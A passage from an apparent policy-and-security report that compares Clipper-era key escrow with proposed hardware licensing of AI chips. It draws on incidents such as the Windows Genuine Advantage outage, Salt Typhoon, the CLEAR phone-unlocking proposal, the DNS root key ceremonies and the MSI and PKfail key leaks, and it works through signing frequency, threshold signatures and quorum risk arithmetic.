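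The main lesson for chip licensing is to limit what each key can sign. AI chips already check their maker's signature on firmware, and a maker that also issued licenses might use the same chain of trust for both. A flaw in the licensing service could then let an attacker sign firmware. Petrie's designs avoid this by giving the license authority its own key pair, whose signatures the chip accepts only on licenses. Governments would also need to be careful about letting others issue licenses. A cloud company with 100,000 chips might reasonably ask to run its own license server, as Terminal Server customers did, and each server would be another place to steal signing power.

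Little of this applies to escrow. An escrowed key is dangerous even without hidden extra powers, because its intended use is reading other people's messages. MD5's weakness need not affect either scheme at the start, because designers can choose a modern method. A similar weakness could matter later for chips whose signature checks are built into their circuits, since nobody could replace the method if someone broke it.

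### Windows Genuine Advantage, August 2007

Windows Genuine Advantage was Microsoft's anti-piracy program. A computer contacted Microsoft's servers, which checked whether its copy of Windows was genuine. On the afternoon of Friday, August 24, 2007, the servers began rejecting customers who had paid.

Microsoft's Windows licensing servers failed after employees accidentally sent them unfinished software. The servers didn't yet have a recent change to the way they decrypted product keys. Nobody had attacked them, and Microsoft's *So what happened?* calls the cause "nothing more than human error." The fault affected both activation, which customers did when they first installed Windows, and validation, a later check. Staff fixed activation in less than 30 minutes by restoring the old software. They expected this to fix validation too, but didn't have the monitoring to see that it hadn't, and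 learned of the problem from customer complaints that evening.

Microsoft's system for checking that copies of Windows were genuine failed for about 19 hours and 45 minutes, from about 3:30 p.m. Pacific time on Friday until 11:15 a.m. on Saturday. Fewer than 12,000 computers were affected worldwide, according to Microsoft's *Update on validation issues*. Each displayed a message saying its copy of Windows was not genuine. Windows Vista also turned off transparent windows and a feature that used memory sticks to speed up the computer. Its built-in security program still found every threat but removed only the severe ones. Security updates continued, and customers could restore everything by repeating the check on Microsoft's website.

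Microsoft insisted that this was not an outage. Cherry (2007), in *Windows Genuine Advantage Outage*, criticized the company for refusing to use the word, but the technical distinction was useful. Microsoft had designed the system to treat a copy as genuine if the servers didn't respond. This protected customers when the connection failed, but not when a working server rejected genuine copies. One customer pointed out in a comment that Microsoft could have ended the false rejections by disconnecting its servers until it had fixed them.

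A chip license authority couldn't use that remedy. Chips in Petrie's designs stop when they run out of licenses, whatever the reason, so disconnecting a faulty server would only stop more of them. But the chips would have some protection that Windows customers lacked, because a chip that failed to get a renewal would keep running until its current license ran out, whereas a mistaken refusal in 2007 took effect immediately. If a million chips had seven-day licenses and no spares, as assumed earlier, a fault as long as Microsoft's would stop about 118,000 of them.

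Some mistakes would be harder to undo. If an authority accidentally ran test software that issued licenses with very high numbers, chips with Petrie's firmware design that had used those licenses would then reject normal ones. A thief who forged high-numbered licenses would cause the same problem. The authority would have to continue from the new numbers, or ask the chip maker for new firmware if no higher number was left.

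Owners might also have trouble proving that they weren't at fault. In a comment on Microsoft's explanation, one software developer in Germany said he had accused his son and his daughter's friend of stealing his license key. He then spent two hours on the phone and online with people who knew nothing about the problem and questioned his key. Similarly, if a server error stopped a data center's chips, officials who didn't yet know about the error might suspect the owner of smuggling them.

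The episode was mild but not unique. Computerworld's *Vista, XP owners considered pirates after WGA meltdown* describes a bug in October 2006 that had also made the servers reject genuine copies. A license authority should expect such faults more often than thefts, because an ordinary mistake is enough to cause one. A comparable error at an escrow agent, such as sending the wrong key component, would delay an investigation without interrupting anyone's calls. Neither chip licensing nor key escrow has an obvious equivalent to the easy website fix.

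### Salt Typhoon and the carriers' wiretap systems

In 1994, the year Clipper became a federal standard, Congress passed the Communications Assistance for Law Enforcement Act (CALEA). It requires US communications companies to build their networks so that police with legal authority can intercept a customer's communications. The companies therefore maintain systems that receive and carry out wiretap orders.

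The Wall Street Journal reported in October 2024 that Chinese state-backed hackers had entered the networks of AT&T, Verizon and Lumen. The hackers, known as Salt Typhoon, might have spent months inside the systems used for court-authorized wiretaps, according to Nextgov's *It’s time to rethink how wiretaps work after Chinese hack, experts say* (2024).

The FBI and CISA, the federal cybersecurity agency, confirmed part of this in November 2024. They said the hackers had stolen customers' call records and compromised the private communications of a limited number of people, most of them in government or politics. They also said the hackers had copied "certain information" that was subject to court-ordered law enforcement requests. The FBI repeated this in April 2025, when it asked the public for tips. Nextgov's *FBI asks public for tips about Salt Typhoon telecom hacks* (2025) reports that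 the known victims by then included at least nine carriers.

The agencies didn't specify whether the copied information was lists of people under surveillance, the records collected about them, or both. They also didn't specify whether the hackers had used the wiretap systems to listen to calls. The Record reports that the hackers intercepted audio and text in some cases, but they might have done that through other parts of the networks. In Nextgov's *Chinese telecom espionage began with ‘much broader’ aims, officials say* (2024), an official noted that CALEA systems handle some orders for spying on foreign agents, but declined to identify which intelligence surveillance systems the hackers had reached. There is good evidence that the hackers obtained surveillance information, but much less that they used the wiretap systems to spy on new targets.

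Even a list of names would be very valuable to a foreign intelligence service, because it could show which of its spies the FBI had discovered. An escrow agent would build a similar list as it released keys. For much the same reason, the 1995 escrow criteria required escrow agents to keep secret whose keys the police had requested.

Officials also struggled to remove the hackers. Investigators had been working on the case since late spring 2024, but in December they believed the hackers probably still had access to some systems.

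Gallagher (2026), in *US Was Warned of Telecoms Risk Years Before Salt Typhoon Hack*, describes a June 2022 report that CISA commissioned and then withheld from the public for four years. The report found "major structural vulnerabilities" in the country's telecommunications networks. Senator Ron Wyden argues that if CISA had published it, Congress could have acted on it and prevented the intrusions. That is hard to establish, because two former officials told Gallagher that the hackers had not broken in through SS7, an old telephone signaling system that was one of the weaknesses in the report. One of the officials said the hackers had used SS7 for some early reconnaissance. Mandatory security standards might still have closed the routes they did use to break in.

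#### The FBI's own system

In February 2026 the FBI found suspicious activity on one of its internal networks. The affected system held records of the numbers called from monitored phones and personal details of people under investigation, according to Associated Press' *FBI investigating ‘suspicious’ cyber activity on system holding sensitive surveillance information* (2026). A source told Reid, Lyngaas and colleagues (2026), in *FBI investigating ‘suspicious’ cyber activities on critical surveillance network*, that the bureau also used the system to manage wiretaps and intelligence warrants.

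*FBI Warns Congress* (Thomas, 2026) reports that the FBI later classified the intrusion as a "major incident," a legal category for breaches that could do demonstrable harm. Officials concluded that the intruders had entered through an outside vendor. News organizations named China as the suspect, but nobody has publicly established a link to Salt Typhoon.

The police would have been a weak point in key escrow even if the escrow agents had made no mistakes. In the Clipper system, a unit key stayed in the investigators' decryption device for as long as the wiretap lasted. An intruder who reached that device could have obtained the keys of wiretap targets without breaking into an escrow agent's safe.

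Supporters of escrow could fairly point out that a Clipper call would have been safer from Salt Typhoon than an ordinary call. Ordinary calls pass through a telephone company's equipment in a form that the company can intercept, so a hacker there may need no key. Someone who intercepted a Clipper call at the carrier would have recorded only encrypted speech, and would have needed the family key and a unit key to understand it. The call would still have been less safe than one encrypted without escrow.

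A simple chip licensing scheme has no counterpart to the carriers' wiretap function, because its servers never handle the data that customers process. The carriers' wiretap records are more comparable, since a regulator would have files on which companies it suspected of smuggling and which licenses it planned to refuse. An intruder who read those files could warn a smuggler to move chips before an inspection, even if the license key stayed inside its hardware module. The age and complexity of the national telephone network are a poor guide to a new escrow or licensing system, which could start with far fewer connections to defend.

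## Whether a key in constant use can be kept safe

Companies already guard keys on which enormous numbers of devices depend, such as the keys phone makers have used for years to sign software updates. If they can protect those, perhaps they could also protect a key that unlocks phones for the police, and a regulator could protect one that licenses AI chips. This is probably the best argument for trusting anyone with a concentrated target. Its main weakness is that a key that has to be available all day is harder to protect than one that can stay in a vault for weeks.

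### The San Bernardino iPhone

In December 2015 a married couple shot and killed 14 people in San Bernardino, California. The FBI had the husband's iPhone but not his passcode, and Apple had no way to extract the data. On February 16, 2016, a federal court ordered the company to help. Apple would have had to write a special version of its operating system and sign it so that the phone would accept it. The order called for software that would run only on this phone, and Apple's updates already had to contain the identifier of the phone they were for.

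Apple's *Motion to Vacate* (2016) asked the court to withdraw the order. MacRumors' *Apple Files Official Motion to Vacate Court Order* (2016) quotes the company's claims that this was "not a case about one isolated iPhone" and that the FBI was seeking a "dangerous power," which Apple said would undermine the security and privacy of hundreds of millions of people.

The software itself seems less dangerous than Apple argued, because a file signed for one phone would not run on another. Apple's argument is stronger for later cases. If the order had stood, other investigators could have asked for the same help. Apple's staff, who had been signing only occasional releases, would then have had to sign a new file for each phone as a regular service for the police.

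The court never settled the question. The FBI reportedly paid a contractor $900,000 to get into the phone. *Order Vacating February 16, 2016 Order* (U.S. District Court for the Central District of California, 2016) ended the case after the government filed a status report on March 28.

### How CLEAR would unlock a phone

Ray Ozzie, who created the office software Lotus Notes and later became Microsoft's chief software architect, thought companies could run such a service safely. Steven Levy described his proposal, CLEAR, in a 2018 WIRED article that Columbia Engineering republished. It would work as follows:

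1. The phone maker generates a key pair. It puts the public key in its phones and keeps the private key in a hardware security module, inside a guarded vault.
2. When someone first sets up a phone, the phone generates a secret PIN that can unlock it. It encrypts the PIN with the maker's public key and stores the result.
3. Police who have the phone and a court order switch it to a recovery mode, read the encrypted PIN from the screen and send it to the maker.
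4. The maker checks the request. Trusted employees then enter the vault and decrypt the PIN with the private key.
5. The police enter the PIN. A chip inside the phone permanently freezes its contents, so nobody can alter the evidence or use the phone again.

CLEAR has no central database like Clipper's, because each phone stores its own encrypted PIN. The maker's private key would still be a concentrated target, but a thief who had it would also need to get hold of each phone. The owner of a frozen phone would probably realize that someone had broken into it.

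Ozzie argued that makers could guard this private key the same way they guard their update keys, so CLEAR would add no weakness they didn't already deal with. Butler Lampson, a Turing Award-winning computer scientist, called the approach "completely reasonable." Apple, Google and Facebook were not interested in adopting it.

An attacker might not need the private key. Eran Tromer, a cryptographer who heard Ozzie present the idea at Columbia University, pointed out a way to trick the police into unlocking someone else's phone. The attacker briefly takes the victim's phone and copies its encrypted PIN, then alters a second phone of the same model to display the encrypted PIN as its own. The police seize the second phone in an investigation, obtain the decrypted PIN from the maker and type it in. The altered phone then sends the PIN to the attacker. In *Eran Tromer's Attack on Ray Ozzie's CLEAR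 Protocol*, Tromer (2018) blames the design for having police trust phones that criminals have handed to them. Experts who had seen the design earlier had missed the flaw. Ozzie accepted that it was real but thought he could fix it.

### Update keys and access keys

Matthew Green, a cryptographer at Johns Hopkins University, rejected the comparison with update keys in *A few thoughts on Ray Ozzie's "Clear" Proposal* (2018). He wrote that staff use an update key about once a month and can revoke it if it turns up in the wrong hands, whereas they might use an escrow key dozens of times a day, and a sophisticated thief could use it undetected. He added that even signing keys leak often, citing Stuxnet as an example. Susan Landau, one of the computer scientists behind the 2015 report on escrow, made the same point about how often staff would use the two keys.

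The National Academies' *Decrypting the Encryption Debate* (2018) compares the two kinds of key in more detail:

| | Update-signing key | Key for unlocking phones |
|---|---|---|
| Use | Infrequent | Perhaps several times a day |
| Staff | A small group of highly trusted people | Probably more people, so a greater risk from insiders |
| Each task | One release for many phones | A separate code for each phone, after checking a court order |
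| What a thief must do next | Write malicious software and get it installed | Get hold of the phone |

By one estimate, American police might make tens of thousands of requests a year to unlock phones. At 30,000 a year, phone makers would together handle about 80 a day. Bellovin, Blaze and colleagues (2018), in *Ray Ozzie's crypto proposal*, add that makers would have to recognize genuine requests from some 15,000 police agencies in the United States alone. They conclude that nobody knows how to keep a key secure under those conditions. The National Academies were more cautious, noting only that supporters and critics disagree about how much the risk would grow.

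Frequent use makes a key harder to protect because it requires changes such as more staff and a faster way to get requests into the vault. The signing itself adds no risk, since a hardware security module can make its thousandth signature as safely as its first. Frequent use also makes misuse harder to spot. If employees open a vault once a month, an extra visit stands out, but one false request among 80 a day might not.

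Ozzie replied that big technology companies already handle keys at scale, and cited Apple's system for verifying thousands of app developers. That system shows a company can run a busy service, but a stolen developer key would presumably do much less harm than a key that unlocks every phone.

Some of Apple's signing keys seem to be in constant use already, and would have given him a better example. According to the article that Columbia Engineering republished, Apple adds a unique ID and a signature each time someone updates an iPhone. If a billion devices updated five times a year, Apple would make about 160 of these signatures a second. The critics' contrast therefore fits the approval of a new release better than its delivery. But a computer can sign updates automatically, whereas CLEAR would need employees to judge whether each police request was genuine.

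Ozzie also suggested replacing the access keys periodically, so that a stolen one would eventually lose its value. Green thought this was useful but probably not enough, partly because a theft would be hard to detect. In his view, almost the only warning would come from the chip that freezes an unlocked phone. Apple had used a similar chip since 2013 to limit passcode guesses, and by 2018 two companies were selling ways around it.

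In *Analysis of the CLEAR Protocol per the National Academies’ Framework* (2018), Bellovin, Blaze and colleagues called CLEAR a sketch rather than a full proposal. Its incompleteness is a fair reason not to make it law, but it also means neither side could show how secure a finished version would be.

### How often a license authority would sign

Chip licenses are signatures, so a license key might seem to belong with update keys. But a license authority could have to sign far more often than a phone maker would unlock phones. On Petrie's assumptions, his 2025 design would need about 23,000 signatures a second for a million chips. If each chip instead needed one license a month, as his firmware design would allow, the rate would be much lower:

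$$\frac{10^{6}\ \text{licenses}}{30 \times 86{,}400\ \text{seconds}} \approx 0.4\ \text{signatures per second}$$

Even this is about 33,000 signatures a day, so by the critics' measure a license key would be in constant use under either design. But the authority wouldn't have to make a separate decision for each signature. If 300 companies owned the million chips, officials could review 300 applications a month and let a computer sign the licenses. Most applicants would be familiar, and most decisions would be the same as the month before. A phone maker can't prepare for police requests this way, because it doesn't know which phones the police will seize.

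### Which designs let the key stay offline

An offline key is stored in a device with no network connection, and staff carry files to and from the device. An authority can use an offline key if it knows what it needs to sign before the chips send their requests.

In Petrie's firmware design, the license issuer knows in advance what it will need to sign, because each license contains only a chip's ID, a license number and an allowance. Staff could take a list of approved chips to the vault once a month and sign the licenses there. At 1,000 signatures a second, a million licenses would take about 17 minutes. Staff could then put the signed licenses on an ordinary server for owners to download.

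The main 2025 design doesn't allow licenses to be signed in advance, because each one must contain a random number that a block on the chip has just generated. A chip that restarts would also need new licenses immediately, at any hour. The authority would therefore need a signing server that was always online, much like the Microsoft service whose key intruders were using in 2023.

Petrie also describes security blocks that use a counter instead of a random number. The authority can predict the next value, so it could sign licenses in advance. Each block would need about 2,000 one-way fuses to record five years of daily licenses. The fuses depend on a voltage supply outside the block, and an attacker who disabled it might be able to use the same license repeatedly.

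| Design | Can the authority sign in advance? | Signatures per second for a million chips | Where the key could be |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firmware, numbered monthly licenses | Yes | 0.4 | Offline |
| Firmware, new request at every start | No | Depends on how often chips restart | Online |
| Security blocks, random numbers, twice a day | No | 23,000 | Online |
| Security blocks, counters, once a day | Yes | 12,000 | Offline |
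| Security blocks, stored secret bits, once a month | No | None; the authority sends some of the secret bits | No signing key, but the database of secrets must be online |

An authority could keep its key offline even with random numbers if it grouped the requests. A server would combine the requests' digests in pairs, then keep combining the results in pairs until a single digest covered a billion requests. Staff would sign only that digest, perhaps twice a day. Each block would receive the signature and about 30 digests, so it could check that its own request was in the group. The blocks would need extra circuitry for this check, and a chip that restarted might wait up to 12 hours for its licenses. Grouping would make the key harder to copy, but an intruder on the server could still get false licenses signed, because the staff couldn't tell from the final digest whether false requests had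 been added.

An intruder who can't copy an online key may still be able to send requests to the hardware security module that holds it. To detect this, the authority could have the module count its signatures. If a million chips each needed one license a month and the module had signed 1.2 million that month, the authority would have to account for the other 200,000. This check is much easier for licenses than for police requests, because the authority knows roughly how many licenses to expect. The count wouldn't reveal a thief who had copied the key and was signing licenses elsewhere.

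Tromer's trick seems to have a counterpart in the main 2025 design, where a licensed company could apparently forward requests from smuggled chips as if they came from its own. This is because a random number doesn't identify the chip it came from, and the blocks have no secret they could use to prove their identity. The authority could limit each company to as many licenses as its registered chips needed, but it would need inspections or a separate identity check to find out which chips were using them.

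### Signing licenses ahead of time

If the authority can predict what it needs to sign, it could sign a whole year of monthly licenses in one session and then leave the key in its vault. Chips could keep running for months even if someone destroyed the key. But if the authority gave owners all 12 licenses at once, it would have little power to halt their chips that year.

The authority could instead store the licenses and release them a month at a time. It could still stop a company by withholding the next file, but the stored licenses would be worth stealing. Twelve million small files might total little more than a gigabyte, so a thief could carry them out on a memory stick. The thief could run the chips named in them for up to a year, but couldn't create licenses for other chips or extend the stolen ones. Keeping later months offline would reduce the loss further. New chips would also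 need licenses, so their buyers would have to wait for the next signing session unless the authority had prepared some in advance.

### Short-lived working keys

The authority could also keep a root key offline and use it to certify a working key for one month at a time. The working key would sign licenses on an online server, so new chips wouldn't have to wait. Petrie doesn't describe this arrangement, and the chips in his designs don't check the date, so they would still accept a working key after its month had ended. An owner who wanted to keep using a stolen working key could also avoid installing the notice that withdrew it.

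License numbers could solve this in the firmware design. Suppose every chip is due to use license 34 in October. The root key's certificate could restrict October's working key to signing licenses with that number, for at most a month's allowance. Someone who stole the working key could then run each chip for at most one extra month, because no chip accepts the same number twice. They also couldn't lock chips out permanently by using a very high license number. The counter version of the security blocks could use a similar limit, but the version with random numbers has no sequence to restrict.

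The chips would have to check two signatures instead of one. The authority would also have to replace the working key on time every month, or the chips would start to halt. Staff would need the root key only 12 times a year, about as often as Green expects a company to use its update-signing key.

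## Splitting keys, separating batches and replacing what is lost

If staff need a root key only once a month, several people or institutions can share control of it, because gathering them that often is practical. Sharing control makes theft harder but can't rule it out, so a license authority would also want to limit how many chips one stolen key affects and have a way to replace that key.

### Secret sharing

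Clipper split each key between two holders and required both to take part, so if either lost its part, nobody could use the key. Secret sharing allows a quorum instead, so that any *k* of *n* holders are enough.

A straight line shows how it works. Suppose the secret is 7, and any two of three holders should be able to recover it. The owner picks a random slope, here 4, and writes

$$y = 7 + 4x$$

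Each holder receives one point on the line. The values at *x* = 1, 2 and 3 are 11, 15 and 19, and the secret is the value at *x* = 0. Together, the holders of 11 and 19 can work out that the line rises by 8 over two steps, or 4 per step, so its value at *x* = 0 is 7. One holder alone can't do this, because lines with many different starting values pass through any single point. Real systems use very large numbers and keep only the remainders after division, so that one share reveals nothing about the secret. If the owner used a curve such as $7 + 4x + 2x^2$, it would take three holders to recover the secret.

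However, the holders have to rebuild the key on one computer to use it. A thief who controlled that computer for a minute could copy the whole key and then use it without the holders.

### Threshold signatures

With a threshold signature, each holder uses its share of the key to calculate part of a signature. Anyone can combine the parts, so the holders never put the key together.

The widely used signature method RSA shows how this is possible. The signer raises the message to a secret power, divides by a public number and keeps the remainder. In a toy version, the message is 2, the secret power is 7 and the public number is 33:

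$$2^7 = 128, \qquad 128 \bmod 33 = 29$$

The signature is 29. Anyone can check it by raising it to a public power, here 3, and dividing by 33 again. The remainder is 2, the original message.

Now suppose two regulators split the secret power 7 into 3 and 4. One calculates $2^3 = 8$ and the other calculates $2^4 = 16$. They multiply the results:

$$8 \times 16 = 128, \qquad 128 \bmod 33 = 29$$

This is the same signature, but neither regulator has told the other its share. With numbers of realistic size, neither could deduce the other's share from the partial result. More elaborate versions let any *k* of *n* holders sign. A chip would need no changes, because it would still check one signature with one public key. Escrow agents could use similar arithmetic to recover the key for a single call without assembling the key that opens all of a user's calls.

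The holders should also create their shares jointly. If one machine generates the key and then divides it, as Clipper's programming workstation did, a thief can copy the key before the split.

Splitting a key also doesn't protect against false requests. If three regulators' servers automatically sign whatever the same approval system sends them, an intruder in that system can get false requests signed without stealing any key shares. To prevent this, each regulator would have to check requests against its own records.

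### The arithmetic of a quorum

Suppose each holder has a 2% chance of losing its share to a thief in a given year, and the risks are independent. If one holder has the whole key, the chance of losing it is 2%. If two holders must both take part, a thief has to rob both of them:

$$0.02 \times 0.02 = 0.04\%$$

If any two of three holders are enough, the thief can rob any of three pairs, or all three holders:

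$$3 \times 0.02^2 \times 0.98 + 0.02^3 \approx 0.12\%$$

Requiring both of two holders to sign gives the best protection against theft here, but makes the key less available. Suppose each holder also has a 2% chance of being unable to sign when needed, perhaps because of a fire or a lost share. If both must sign, the chance that signing fails is $1 - 0.98^2$, or about 4%. If any two of three can sign, it fails only when at least two are unavailable, and the chance of that is again about 0.12%.

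These figures change a great deal if one event can affect every holder. The holders might all run the same faulty software, buy their equipment from the same supplier, or answer to the same government. Suppose such an event has a 0.5% chance of exposing every share in a year. With two of two, the total risk of theft becomes

$$0.5\% + 99.5\% \times 0.04\% \approx 0.54\%$$

The table gives the results for several rules, with the same 0.5% added to the risk that the holders can't sign.

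| Holders needed | Theft, independent risks only | Unable to sign, independent risks only | Theft, with common cause | Unable to sign, with common cause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One of one | 2% | 2% | 2.5% | 2.5% |
| Two of two | 0.04% | 4.0% | 0.54% | 4.4% |
| Two of three | 0.12% | 0.12% | 0.62% | 0.62% |
| Three of five | 0.008% | 0.008% | 0.51% | 0.51% |

Requiring two holders instead of one cuts the risk of theft by a factor of 50 if nothing can compromise both at once, but by a factor of less than five if a common cause can. The common cause then accounts for more than 90% of the remaining risk. Requiring three of five holders instead of two of three cuts the independent risk by a factor of 15, but the total risk of theft falls only from 0.62% to 0.51%. These percentages are illustrative, but an authority should probably care more about how different its holders are than how many it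 has.

The calculation also assumes that the holders replace their shares every year, so a share stolen one year is useless the next. Thieves would then have about a 1.2% chance of collecting two of the three shares within ten years, ignoring events that expose several shares at once. If the holders never replaced their shares, the chance would be about 8.8%.

Holders can make this change without changing the secret. In the straight-line example, they could add a second random line that starts at zero, such as $y = 5x$. Their shares would become 16, 25 and 34, and the secret would still be 7. A thief who combined the first holder's old share, 11, with the second holder's new one, 25, would get −3.

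### Licenses signed by several governments

Petrie suggested in 2024 that several regulators could sign each license, or that a chip could accept a license signed by only a fraction of them, such as two thirds. He notes that the choice depends on both technical considerations and which organizations regulate AI chips.

The most detailed proposal comes from Petrie and Aarne (2025), in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*. It concerns the secure processor that would sit beside each AI chip and enforce agreed rules. The processor would store a list of authorized parties and their public keys. When an update arrived, it would:

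1. calculate the update's digest;
2. ignore signatures from anyone not on the list, and any extra signature from a party it had already counted;
3. check each remaining signature with that party's public key; and
4. install the update once it had counted *k* valid signatures.

Unlike a threshold signature, this method gives each party its own ordinary key. Governments could use different equipment and software, which would remove some common causes of failure, and everyone could see who had approved an update. However, the device has to store *n* public keys and check *k* signatures, which is more work. The small security blocks in Petrie's 2025 design could probably check several signatures one after another with the same circuit, but each renewal would take longer.

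A quorum keeps any single party from imposing excessive restrictions, but it also determines who can block a decision. If *k* of *n* governments must sign, any $n - k + 1$ of them can prevent a signature by refusing. A refusal leaves rules unchanged if they stay in force until someone changes them, but it stops the chips if their licenses expire. With five governments and a rule of four of five, two could halt every chip that depended on the system. Requiring all five to sign would protect better against stolen keys, but would let any one government halt the chips.

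The authorized parties might choose different rules for different decisions. Petrie and Aarne suggest a supermajority for changes to the whole system and a smaller majority for adjusting a number within a fixed range. An update could also change the list of authorized parties, which is useful if a government's key needs replacing. But a thief who briefly held enough keys could lock out all the genuine parties by removing them from the list, so changing it should require more signatures than a routine license.

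Secret approvals are harder to rule out. A government can show that it signed an update by producing the signature, but Petrie and Aarne think that showing it had not signed one would probably require hardware-backed evidence from every device that contained its private key.

### The DNS root key

A quorum already guards the root key of the Domain Name System (DNS), which turns names such as example.com into numerical addresses. Since 2010 the DNS root has carried signatures that let computers check whether its answers are genuine. ICANN, the nonprofit that coordinates internet names, manages the root key through a service called IANA.

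ICANN has two sites for the root key. It generated the latest key in Culpeper, Virginia (IANA, *Root KSK Ceremony 53 Day 2*, 2024), and scheduled its transfer to El Segundo, California, for July 2024 (IANA, *Root KSK Ceremony 54*, 2024). Each site has seven outside officers. Under IANA's *Root Zone KSK Operator Key Management Policy* (2025), it takes three of them to activate a hardware security module, and they must stay while it is active. Seven other people hold shares of the key that encrypts the backups. Five of them can rebuild that key after a disaster, and all seven must prove once a year that they still have their shares.

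CircleID's *Verisign’s Role in Securing the DNS Through Key Signing Ceremonies* (2023) describes what happens at a signing session. Verisign, the company that maintains the root directory, sends ICANN a file of public keys to sign. Staff start a laptop from a read-only disk and load the file. The laptop turns the file's digest into a list of 32 words. A Verisign representative, whose identity the staff have checked, reads out the words calculated from Verisign's own copy. If the lists match, the module signs nine bundles of keys for the next quarter. Comparing the lists protects against a substituted file, which a quorum alone might approve by mistake.

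ICANN holds these sessions about four times a year, so the root key signs about 36 bundles a year. Weekly licenses for a million chips would need 52 million signatures a year. The DNS also needs frequent signatures, but Verisign makes those with a separate key, which the root key certifies. The ceremony is therefore good evidence that a quorum can guard a root key, but much weaker evidence that one can guard a key that signs licenses all day. It would also be too slow in an emergency, because the policy requires ICANN to be able to hold a session at 30 days' notice, and chips with seven-day licenses would have stopped by then.

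Each module contains the whole root key, and the officers' smart cards only unlock it. The cards stay at the site, in safe deposit boxes that the officers open with their own keys, and the published policy prescribes the same PIN for every card. Someone who seized the building could presumably drill open three boxes and use the cards. The quorum is better protection against dishonest employees, who would have to do this unnoticed. Both sites are also in one country. An alternative design, *Proposed Process Flow No. 6*, would have divided the key itself among several organizations.

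The latest audit of the root key was the sixteenth in a row with no exceptions, according to IANA (2026). But the system has run into two common causes of trouble that a calculation assuming independent failures would have missed. One was a shared supplier. In April 2023 IANA learned that the manufacturer of its security modules was ending production. ICANN's *2024 Hardware Security Module Replacement* (2024) explains that the modules couldn't export the root key to another company's device, so ICANN had to generate a new key and get it adopted across the whole internet. Verisign had used the same product for its frequent signatures. *Root Zone DNSSEC Operational Update* (Wessels, 2025) announced that Verisign planned to switch to a module from ICANN's new supplier in July 2025.

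The other was the COVID-19 pandemic. Wessels and Arends (2026), in *The 2024-2026 Root Zone KSK Rollover*, report that remote attendance had to replace in-person attendance at ceremonies in 2021, and that normal ceremonies resumed only in 2022. IANA had revised its policy in April 2020, and ICANN may now prepare signatures further ahead than usual when it doubts that it can hold later ceremonies, and withhold them until they are due.

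### A separate key for each batch

Suppose an authority follows Petrie's advice and divides a million chips into ten equal batches, each with its own license key. Suppose also that each key has a 2% chance of being stolen in a given year.

| Arrangement | Chips affected by one theft | Chance of at least one theft a year | Chance of losing control of all chips in a year | Average number affected a year |
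|---|---|---|---|---|
| One key | 1,000,000 | 2% | 2% | 20,000 |
| Ten keys in separate vaults | 100,000 | 18% | Practically zero | 20,000 |
| Ten keys in one vault | 1,000,000 | 2% | 2% | 20,000 |

Ten separately guarded keys reduce the loss from one theft by 90%, but a theft becomes about nine times as likely. The average loss therefore stays the same, as it does when users are divided among escrow agents. If all the keys are in one vault, a thief can take them together, and the authority gains nothing from splitting them. The last row assumes that a break-in exposes every key, as would also happen if ten security modules accepted requests from the same compromised server.

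Ten batches might still be too few, because one stolen key would unlock 100,000 chips, ten times Petrie's threshold of 10,000. Keeping each batch to 10,000 chips would take 100 keys.

The authority would also have to decide which chips went into which batch. If each data center had its own key, destroying one key would stop that data center but leave the others running. If the authority instead spread ten batches evenly across the data centers, losing one key would stop about a tenth of the chips in each, or 5,000 in a data center with 50,000. Mixing would also mean that a smuggler with one stolen key could run only about a tenth of a random shipment, though the smuggler might learn to buy chips from the batch that key works on.

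In Petrie's 2025 design, separate keys could complicate manufacturing. He would put the license authority's public key in mask ROM, memory whose contents come from the patterned plates, or masks, used to print the circuit. Every chip printed with the same masks has the same key, so a new key would require at least one new mask. The manufacturer could instead write the key into one-way fuses after printing the chip, but Petrie prefers mask ROM because it reduces the risk of accidental or deliberate errors. The manufacturer could also print all ten public keys on every chip and use fuses to select one, but the selection would then need protection against tampering.

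### Keys that device makers couldn't replace

How hard it is to recover from a stolen key depends on where devices store the public key they trust. A certification authority can revoke a driver maker's certificate, although in the Stuxnet case revocation left existing signatures valid. Recovery is much harder when the trusted key is in the machine itself, as two failures in personal computers show.

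In 2023 an extortion gang called Money Message published data stolen from MSI, a Taiwanese computer maker that had refused to pay a ransom. Help Net Security's *MSI's firmware, Intel Boot Guard private keys leaked* reports that the security company Binarly found private keys in the files for signing the firmware of 57 MSI products. Binarly also found private keys for Intel Boot Guard, which checks the first firmware a computer loads. The Boot Guard keys affected 116 products, or 166 according to Tom's Hardware's *Boot Guard Keys From MSI Hack Posted, Endangering PCs*.

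A computer with Boot Guard has a digest in its hardware fuses that identifies the key information it should trust. Nobody can change this digest (Binarly, 2025), so computers were still vulnerable years after the leak. Binarly's chief executive, Alex Matrosov, called such leaks a potential "complete disaster" for device makers, according to Duo's *Intel BootGuard Firmware Signing Keys Found in MSI Data Leak*. MSI told customers to download firmware only from its official website, which reduced the chance of installing a malicious update but didn't make the computers reject one. An attacker would still have had to get the malicious firmware onto each machine.

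Separate keys didn't contain the damage either. However MSI had divided its keys among products, the gang obtained the keys for many products at once. Binarly's *Dissecting Intel's Explanation of Key Usage in Integrated Firmware Images (IFWI)* also reports that several manufacturers had used the same Boot Guard keys, although each should have generated its own. A leak at one company could therefore endanger another's customers.

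The other failure, which Binarly disclosed in July 2024 and named PKfail, involved the platform key, the top key of Secure Boot in personal computers. This key controls changes to the lists of software that a computer will or won't load at startup. American Megatrends International, a firmware supplier, had provided a default platform key that it didn't intend for finished products. Several large computer makers failed to replace it, as SecurityWeek explains. The private key then leaked on the software-sharing site GitHub in 2022, according to TechSpot's *PKfail security flaw far more extensive*.

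Binarly's *PKfail* found untrusted platform keys in more than 10% of the firmware images it had collected. The 22 keys appeared in almost 900 kinds of device, in firmware dating from May 2012 to June 2024. Binarly also let people upload firmware for checking, and a later conference presentation, *PKfail* (2024), counted 791 affected images among 10,095 uploads, or 7.8%. People chose what to upload, so neither figure is a reliable estimate for all computers. TechSpot reports that the uploads included firmware from medical devices, cash machines and voting machines.

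Owners could repair PKfail because the platform key is stored in memory that an update can change. CERT/CC, a center that coordinates responses to software flaws, advised owners to install new firmware from their computer's manufacturer. Microsoft and its partners also released a tool that replaces the test key. Someone still had to run the update on every affected machine.

| Where the trusted key is | Example | How to replace it |
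|---|---|---|
| Servers run by the key's owner | Microsoft's email service, 2023 | The owner changes its own servers |
| Memory that an update can change | PKfail | Each device owner installs an update |
| Signed firmware | Petrie's 2024 license design | The maker signs new firmware, and each chip owner installs it |
| Fuses | Boot Guard on MSI computers | Replace the hardware |
| The printed circuit | Petrie's 2025 license design | Replace the chip |

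### Replacing a working root key

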